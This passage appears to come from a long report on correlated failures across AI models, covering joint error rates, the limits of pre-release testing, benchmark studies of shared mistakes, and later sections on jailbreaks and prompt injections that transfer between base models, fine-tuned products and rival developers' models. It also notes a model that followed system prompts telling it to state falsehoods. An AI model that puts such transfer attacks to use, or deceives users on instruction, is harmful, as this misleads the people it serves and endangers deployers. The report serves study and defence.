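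Williams and colleagues also left out traffic from OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, and from the business version of ChatGPT. This gap matters more for harms across deployers, because their main forecasts cover people who chat with OpenAI's own product but not the customers, patients or job applicants who encounter the model through a deployer.

### One error rate, many possible joint harms

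Testing a hiring model on its own can measure how often it wrongly rejects qualified applicants, but not how often a rival's model wrongly rejects the same people. If each model is known to wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, the share whom both reject could be anything from zero to 10%. It would be 1% if the two models made their errors independently. Further tests of the first model alone would not narrow that range. In statistical terms, the joint failure rate is not identified, because many different values of it fit the same test results.

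The joint rate also depends on market share. Suppose each qualified person applies to three employers chosen at random. The employers that use the model all give the same person the same answer. The others each use their own system, which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, independently of the model and of the other systems.

| Share of employers that use the model | Qualified applicants rejected by all three employers, per 100,000 |
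|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 134 |
| 50% | 1,675 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

The model's test result is 10% in every row. At a 10% market share, the model adds only 34 systemic rejections per 100,000 people, which an investigator might not notice. At a 50% share, there are nearly seventeen times as many systemic rejections as there would be without the model.

Deployers can also change the share of qualified applicants who are rejected everywhere through the cutoffs they choose. Suppose three firms use the same score, and qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the firms reject everyone below 10, 30 and 50, all three reject the 10% who score below 10. If the most lenient firm then raises its cutoff to 30, the share rejected everywhere triples to 30%. When firms share a score, the lowest cutoff determines how many people they all reject, and the developer cannot test in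 advance what that cutoff will be.

A test of one model can set an upper limit on joint harm. If the model wrongly rejects 0.1% of qualified applicants, then at most 0.1% of the qualified people who apply to at least one employer using it can be wrongly rejected everywhere they apply. Making a model more accurate therefore helps even when nobody knows how its errors overlap with those of other models. But the limit holds only if the deployer uses the model as the developer tested it, with the same cutoff, and if the applicants resemble the people in the test.

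Outside testers would not remove this limit. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers can't ensure safety by evaluating themselves, partly because they have a commercial incentive to release their models. Outsiders may well be more willing to report bad results, but if they examine only the new model, they too learn its error rate and not the overlap.

### Tests that come before the cause

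Harms that depend on wide adoption are hard to catch before release because the adoption hasn't happened yet. Suppose each day of skilled work has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a serious jailbreak in a model. A team that spends 100 working days searching before release has about a 10% chance of finding one. If the model becomes popular and attackers spend 10,000 days searching, they are almost certain to find one.

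Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is useful evidence of how the safeguards withstood attacks up to then. A developer can pay for more testing, but it can only guess how much effort attackers will put into breaking a successful product, or what new techniques they will have in a year.

*The Watchtower Imperative* cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. Developers already test how often hidden instructions succeed against a new model before releasing it, so the paper overstates its case when it treats such attacks as invisible to these tests. But developers can't yet observe how many attackers will try, which deployers those attackers will choose, or whether one set of instructions will work against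 all of those deployers.

OpenAI warns that people may also use a more capable model differently, so conversations with the old model become a poor guide to how the new one will behave. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the rate of misbehaviour for the typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to system prompts during the same period may explain some of this variation.

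Other harms take longer to appear than the tests last. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and reduced social contact. A developer could look for such effects before release by following volunteers for several months, since a person can grow dependent on a chatbot whether or not millions of others use it. But commercial schedules leave little time for such a study. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after publishing the system card for Fable 5.1.

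### Changes after the test

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and filters, and deployers can change any of them. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A deployer that writes a different prompt may lose that improvement. The model was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to state falsehoods, at least where little harm seemed likely. Two deployers could therefore get different degrees of honesty from the same model.

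Deployers can also change the parameters of open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that people can remove these models' safeguards more easily than those of hosted models and can run them where nobody monitors their use. The developer's tests therefore measure the original model, which may differ greatly from the versions deployers use.

Developers also keep changing their models. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. OpenAI tested each of these models, but a deployer's own tests of one version can become outdated when the deployer moves to the next. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says the model behaves differently from earlier ones in several ways and includes advice on instructions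 written for those earlier models. Testing an update also doesn't guarantee that it is harmless. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. It wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. For a base model, those settings include products that other companies have not built yet.

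### What developers could measure early

Developers could learn much more before wide adoption than their system cards now report, starting with how much a new model's errors overlap with those of other models. A developer can give its new model and the leading existing ones the same questions, record which ones each model gets wrong, and compare how often the models fail together with how often they would if their errors were independent. Researchers already do this with released models. If the new model missed the same illnesses or misunderstood the same accents as its rivals, the developer would find out in time to retrain it.

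Testing whether two models fail on the same questions works best for common errors. If each model independently fails on 10% of questions, a test of 10,000 questions should produce about 100 joint failures, enough to show whether the actual number is unusually high. If each fails on one question in a thousand, the expected number is 0.01, and even a strong overlap might produce only a handful of joint failures. The comparison also leaves out models that rivals have not yet released, and the prompts, data and cutoffs that deployers will add.

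The developer could then use the measured overlap in a simulated market, varying the model's market share, the deployers' cutoffs and the number of places each person applies to. This would show which conditions make the harm large, though it wouldn't predict the actual harm. In the example with three employers, systemic rejections are rare at a market share of 10% but a serious problem at 50%. A regulator could decide in advance to examine real hiring records once the share reached, say, 25%. The simulation would still miss anything its designers left out, such as employers copying one another's cutoffs.

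Staged rollout replaces some of these assumptions with observations. The developer first gives the model to a small group, looks for problems and then extends access. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic also restricts access by type of user. Everyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has weaker safeguards in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

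A staged rollout is a powerful test for rare faults. If 1% of a billion daily uses go to the new model, three days provide 30 million trials. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one failure in ten million uses, or 100 a day at full scale. That is 3,000 times lower than the limit after 10,000 clean trials. The limit holds only if somebody would notice a failure.

A small rollout is a poor test for joint harms, such as several employers rejecting the same applicant, because few people encounter the model in more than one place. If 1% of employers use it, someone who applies to three employers at random has a one-in-a-million chance of encountering it at all three. A developer could instead offer the model to every employer in one town and compare the outcomes with those in similar towns. This could reveal joint rejections, but the town's residents would bear the risk. Neither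 design would reveal much about the attackers that wide adoption would attract.

Early tests can also include typical downstream products. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it published feedback from early-access customers who had run their own tests. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. By the rule of three, however, 100 conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3%. Tools that would change the bank's records return made-up responses during these tests, so the agents' effects on its real systems remain untested.

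More realistic simulations are possible. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools that a programming agent operates. At first, a second model that compared real and simulated records side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the team gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The team had unusually complete records because the users were OpenAI's own employees. A developer would need its deployers' cooperation to simulate their products this way.

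With deployers' cooperation, a developer could replay requests from many of them through a new model before release, keeping each deployer's prompt and filters, and count how often the products fail on the same kinds of request. Outside researchers lack such data, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When OpenAI used it to estimate how often its models misbehave in real use, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about eleven of the actual rates. But WildChat contains ordinary chats, so it can't replace a bank's or hospital's records.

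If deployers would not share their data, the developer could build thirty typical products itself and try the same attacks on all of them. This would show how far different prompts, tools and filters prevent a shared failure, but it would miss unusual products and combinations that nobody has thought of. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects AI agents to show some behaviour that is hard to anticipate before deployment, so it calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing them.

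## Benchmark studies of whether different models make the same mistakes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Every model answers the same questions, so the published results form a failure matrix that records which models failed on each question, rather than which models failed each person. Researchers can use it to count how often two models fail on the same question.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

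*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score. The Hugging Face data covered 349 mostly open-weight models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The data from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, covered 71 models from 15 companies and 14,042 questions with four options each.

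Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option, using only questions that both models got wrong. On HELM, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if both models guessed at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. All the pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM matched more often than expected from random guessing.

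Some of the closest matches have an obvious cause. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, and one of them is apparently the other with image input added. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.87%, though the researchers knew of no announced connection between them. A deployer that had bought from both companies as a precaution would have gained almost no protection on these questions.

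The team then ran a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement when the other recorded features stay the same. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

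In a regression on HELM data, higher accuracy was about six times as strongly associated with shared errors as coming from the same company. This doesn't show that making a model more accurate causes its errors to match those of other models. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, so accurate models may favour them. An accurate model makes few simple errors, and many of its remaining mistakes may be on questions where one wrong option is especially plausible.

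### A simulated hiring market

For a more realistic task, Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They scored 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and treated those scores as correct. For two models from different companies, the deviations from the human scores typically had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was not clearly different for models from the same company. This figure is probably too high, because a mistake by the human scorer counts as the same error by every model.

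The team used the models' scores to simulate a market in which every firm is filling the same kind of job and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, an applicant would have a 0.3% (0.75²⁰) chance of getting no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. That share was slightly higher when all the firms used models from the same company, or when each used the latest model from one of five companies. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants and shut out the other 75%.

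The 0.3% baseline describes firms that ignore the résumés, so it is too low a standard. The résumés came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting and finance), and some applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job. Twenty firms with perfect judgement would all interview the same people and exclude the other 75%. Judging the harm requires knowing how many of the excluded 20% were good candidates. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be reasonable when a résumé is a poor fit.

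They also simulated markets in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each firm. The results broadly matched the theory of hiring markets. Firms that shared one model hired fewer of the best applicants, but the people hired got jobs they liked better. Someone who sent 30 applications instead of one was about twice as likely to be hired when firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms did best with the latest models from different companies. These models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

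*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) found less reason to worry about exclusion. It compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but people whom all of them failed were rare, and rewording the prompt changed a single model's predictions somewhat. The 20% in the hiring simulation therefore shouldn't be read as a general rate. It depends on the task and on how selective the firms are, and a firm that interviews only a quarter of its applicants rejects most of them whichever model it uses.

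### A similarity score that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that uses every question, including those the models got right. It is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A language model gives each answer option a probability. Observed agreement is the average chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. To calculate it, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products and average the result over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models, as accurate as the two being compared, would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the questions and wrong options.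 A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means complete agreement.

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

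Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, which agrees with the regression by Kim and colleagues. Variants released by a single company can't explain this pattern, because the comparison excluded pairs of models from the same developer.

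Similar errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. In the same study, nine models judged other models' written answers and gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, the largest Qwen 2.5 model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had been right more often on the multiple-choice version, at 51% compared with 41%. Kim and colleagues observed a related effect on the leaderboards, where a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

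### Shared data and shared base models

Leaderboards reveal little about why two models resemble each other, but an experiment can change one component at a time, as Bommasani and colleagues did in *Picking on the Same Person*. They divided the rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently, so a value of 1 means no excess.

To test the effect of shared data, the team trained simple models on three datasets often used in fairness research. With US census survey data, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. In one version of the experiment, all three models learned from records of the same people. In the other, each learned from different people in the same survey. Sharing records generally, though not always, produced more systemic failures,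 while error rates stayed almost the same.

The excess appeared mostly at the individual level. When the team compared racial groups in the census data, the ratio stayed close to 1. An audit that checks only whether a system treats groups equally could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

The results for shared base models were less consistent. The team used CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text, to build systems that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Systems trained from scratch had the most joint failures, although the team had expected the CLIP-based systems to fail together more often. The researchers suspect that the systems trained from scratch learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid this. A shared base model may therefore reduce joint failures when everyone would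 otherwise train on the same narrow dataset.

Systems that trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP failed together more than systems that fine-tuned the whole model. The same was true of systems built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. But fine-tuning only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters led to about as many joint failures as fine-tuning all of them. The proportion of parameters that two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

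In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, studied fine-tuned products from an insurer's viewpoint. They fine-tuned eight image models and eight language models, each on four tasks. A base model that led to few errors on one task usually did so on the others. On every image task, for example, products built on two of the VGG models made fewer errors than products built on two of the ResNet models. The pattern was weaker for sorting news articles than for the other three language tasks, which involved judging sentiment or emotion.

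This is a correlation between average error rates, so it doesn't show whether the products fail on the same cases. The average still matters to an insurer, because a weak base model could increase claims from every product built on it. Each correlation was calculated from only eight base models. Li and colleagues also used small samples and did not try to make the products as accurate as possible. Neither they nor Bommasani and colleagues tested commercial products built on a current base model.

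### When hard questions look like shared errors

Two models can also fail on the same questions because some questions are hard for all models. Suppose two unrelated models answer 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Each fails on 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and their failures are independent within each set of questions.

| Questions | Failures per model | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|
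| 100 easy | 10 | 1 |
| 100 hard | 50 | 25 |
| All 200 | 60 | 26 |

An analyst who ignores differences in question difficulty would expect two models that each fail 30% of 200 questions to fail together on 18 of them (0.3 × 0.3 × 200). Here they fail together on 26, or 44% more, and their failures have a correlation of 0.19, even though the models share only the list of questions.

Tempting wrong answers can mislead an analyst in the same way. If three-quarters of wrong answers go to one tempting option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²). That is nearly the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. Comparing their figure with random guessing can't show how much of the agreement comes from the models and how much from the questions.

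Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with this problem in mind. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. The researchers fitted these values to the data, subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result, and checked whether the differences still correlated between models.

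The correlations were strong, as in the earlier studies, under the assumption that all questions were equally difficult. They shrank substantially when difficulty could vary, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own failures. Suppose ten models all miss the same 20 questions because they learned from a textbook with an error in it. If the data contain only those ten models, the method will treat the questions as extremely hard and find no excess agreement. The shared error becomes visible if the analyst adds ten models that learned from other books and answer the questions correctly.

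Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. When they analysed OpenAI's models on HELM alone, the excess correlation almost disappeared, then reappeared as they added models from other companies. Similarly, the similarity among 40 income-prediction models of one type showed up only after they added other types. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of joint failures as independent. An analyst must therefore decide in advance which causes of agreement the baseline should allow for, and Jo and colleagues recommend checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines.

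On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into two clusters that matched shared origins, such as a common contributor or model family, but not overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. The researchers conclude that some of the similarity is real. On the HELM leaderboard, by contrast, a single ability score accounted for most of the differences between models. The HELM models may fail independently once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that the method can't detect what they share.

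Goel and colleagues had also considered question difficulty. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Both groups could be right, because this check concerns the trend, whereas Jo and colleagues question how much excess similarity there was in the first place.

Another way to address the problem is to use evidence from outside the benchmark. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better each pair's texts compressed together than separately, as a sign of shared patterns. They then tested whether pairs with more distinct texts shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. For each pair and question, they used the other models'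 wrong answers to estimate how often the two would share a wrong answer by chance, so a tempting wrong option raised this baseline.

The more distinct pairs of models shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even when the analysis controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. The models wrote the texts for other prompts, so the difficulty of the benchmark questions probably doesn't explain the association, and some pairs of models do seem to make the same mistakes.

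Human errors offer another comparison, because people also find some questions harder than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research, so those forecasters may have faced easier or more varied questions.

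Two systems may give a patient the same wrong diagnosis because they share a flaw or because the case is hard. The result is the same for the patient, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model from another family may correct a flaw found in only one family, but if the case is hard for every model, changing supplier won't help, and the patient needs another test or a specialist.

### Tests on models from 2026

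Most of the models in these studies are now old. The newest models in the hiring simulation included GPT-4o mini and a version of Claude Sonnet from October 2024. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In a smaller group of 15 models, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks. On a harder one, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Switching suppliers therefore reduced the correlation only slightly, though Chen's figures don't separate errors caused by flaws the models share from errors caused by questions that are hard for all of them.

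On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.1%. As in the calculation for 100 deployers, pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often all of them fail at once. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Multiple-choice tests may also hide joint failures, because with enough models at least one will probably guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them.

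A faulty answer key would have the opposite effect, since it marks every model that gives the right answer as wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unknown quantities and found an average correlation of 0.83 between their errors, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. The paper lists faulty answers in the key as a possible cause, along with similar training text and the way the questions were built.

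Models also make the same mistakes in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote did worse partly because weaker models can outvote the best one. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat using the best one.

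### What follows for a deployer with two suppliers

How well a second supplier protects a deployer against wrong answers depends on the error rates of both models, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation r between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

One study used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to get judgments from 15 open-weight models on whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

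The formula shows why a lower correlation may make so little difference. The table shows an example in which a deployer's current model is wrong 10% of the time and possible second models have correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 with it.

| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
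| Completely independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |

A less accurate model from another family is no better here than an equally accurate one from the same family. Suppose the deployer has the second model check the first model's yes-or-no decisions and sends every disagreement to a member of staff. A checker from another family with a 10% error rate would expose about two-thirds of the first model's errors. The remaining third would go through because both models would give the same wrong answer.

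A deployer should therefore choose the pair by testing both models on its own cases, with its own prompts and verified answers, and counting the cases that both get wrong. Picking models from different companies is a poor substitute for this test, as the match between Google's and Writer's models shows. Choosing models that differ can help a little. When Tieman and Markou selected groups of five models for the variety of their texts, a majority vote gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than in other equally capable groups.

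Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no verified answers. The deployer asks both models about two opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

A system that sends only disagreements to human reviewers will miss the mistakes that models share, so somebody also has to review answers on which the models agree. If staff check 300 randomly chosen agreed answers and find no mistakes, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% for the error rate among agreed answers.

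## Experiments on attacks that work against many products at once

The joint failures in benchmark studies are accidental, but attackers look for failures on purpose. When many products run on the same base model, an attack found in a single search may work against all of them.

### Why wide use raises the reward

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal:

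value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the weakness and building the attack

Suppose a jailbreak costs $50,000 to find and earns $1,000 from each deployer it works on. The attacker loses $30,000 if the model has 20 deployers but makes $450,000 if it has 500. The higher cost of attacking a widely used product doesn't cancel this advantage. As Carlini and colleagues point out, attacking software with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than attacking software with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper.

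*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly proves that once enough AI agents share a component, it becomes a better target for an attacker than the alternatives. The reward for breaking the shared component grows with the number of agents, while the reward for attacking other targets stays the same. Policy can raise the number of agents at which this happens, for example by making the component harder to attack.

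Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken attackers' preference for widely used software. Language models make it cheap to search little-used software for easy flaws, so criminals may soon profit from attacking thousands of small targets. Choosing an obscure base model to avoid attention would then give a deployer less protection.

### Products fine-tuned from one base model

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks found on a public base model also work on models fine-tuned from it. The team fine-tuned each of eight open-weight chat models on five public datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. The simulated attacker could study the base model freely but never saw or queried the fine-tuned target. For each of 100 harmful requests, the team counted a jailbreak as successful only if it worked on both models.

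The success rate of the team's own attack ranged from 62.6% on models derived from Llama 2 13B to 89.0% on those derived from DeepSeek 7B. An older method succeeded 9.4% to 39.6% of the time under the same conditions. Extra training on human preferences after fine-tuning lowered the new attack's success rate, but only to between 54% and 76%. Quantising the models made little difference. Six existing defences helped modestly. In tests on four of the base models, the best defence for each still left a success rate of 47% to 67%.

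Real deployers may be somewhat safer than these figures suggest. The attacker prepared by studying other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and the team had made those versions in the same way as the target. The base models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

A shared base model explains only part of the success, because jailbreaks built on an unrelated base model often worked too, in many cases more than 60% of the time. Sharing a base model made the clearest difference for Llama 2 13B. Jailbreaks found on it worked about 62% of the time on its own descendants and about 37% of the time on the descendants of other models.

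### Why a weakness carries over

Models with a common ancestor share weights, but they usually share training data and safety training too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of shared weights from that of shared training data. The team used base models trained on 25 different collections of text, with three separate training runs for each collection. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and compared which prompts worked.

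| What the two models share | Correlation between the prompts that work on each | Chance that a reliable jailbreak for one is also reliable for the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A jailbreak counts as reliable here if it works at least 90% of the time. The 75% figure looks low beside a correlation of 0.984 partly because this cutoff is strict. For example, a prompt that works 18 times out of 20 on one model and 17 times out of 20 on the other does not count as reliable on both.

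Sharing weights matters more than sharing data. When the team repeated one training run with the same data, in the same order and from the same starting point, small differences in computation still produced a different model, whose correlation with the original was only about 0.84. But the strongest jailbreaks transferred well whether or not the models shared training data. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from a separate run on the same data, and 92% as often on a model trained on different data.

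Similar safety training may explain some of that remaining overlap. All the models in the table had the same safety training, so the comparison can't show how much it contributed. Replacing the safety examples left the advantage of a shared base model almost unchanged. The models had only a billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of a leading commercial model.

An attack may also work on several models because they have similar internal representations, which are the patterns of numbers a model produces while it processes text. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, treated two models as similar if harmless prompts that were close together in one model's representations were also close together in the other's. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. Very similar models were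 always vulnerable to many of the same jailbreaks, but some dissimilar pairs were too.

To test whether similarity was the cause, the researchers trained three models to imitate the answers of a model from another family to harmless requests. Each imitator's representations became more like those of the model it imitated, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked more often on that model. The training data included none of the imitated model's answers to harmful requests. This is the best evidence that similar representations can spread a weakness between models that share neither weights nor safety examples.

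Developers often train one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures its effect on whole groups of models. A group's score is the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of its models, divided by the total number of models in the group. For example, if the aim is to break 17 of 20 models, the score is 0.05 (1/20) when one attack is enough and 0.85 (17/20) when each of the 17 needs its own attack.

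The team trained 20 image classifiers to copy one teacher's labels for handwritten digits. Attackers then needed substantially fewer attacks to break 85% of the group. The usual success rate against individual models did not show this change. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus also had lower scores than the models they came from. The search used to estimate these scores can miss efficient attacks, so the true scores may be lower, with or without distillation.

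### Attacks on other developers' models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test across developers, a public competition in which 464 people tried prompt injection on AI agents using emails, web pages and files. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

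The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. This suggests that if a deployer's backup model is less secure than its main one, an attack that breaks the main model has a good chance of breaking the backup.

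These rates may be too high, because contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model before trying it on another. They could also see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. Still, 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect this happened because developers use similar methods to train their models to follow instructions. The pattern fits that explanation, but the competition didn't vary the training, so it can't rule out others.

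Jailbreaks built on open-weight models can also work on commercial ones. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), early examples succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters worked 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro.

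Attack success rates can mislead if a model would have answered some of the requests anyway. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested images designed to make models comply with harmful requests. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of requests without the attack and 26% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% to 20%. The attack barely raised GPT-5's rate, so reporting only the 26% would have overstated its effect. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test, also notes that attacks tuned to one model don't always work well on others.

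An attack method can work on more models than any single prompt, because it can produce a different prompt for each model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published methods and ran them on ten models. Twenty of the methods succeeded at least half the time on six or more models.

### Later versions of a model

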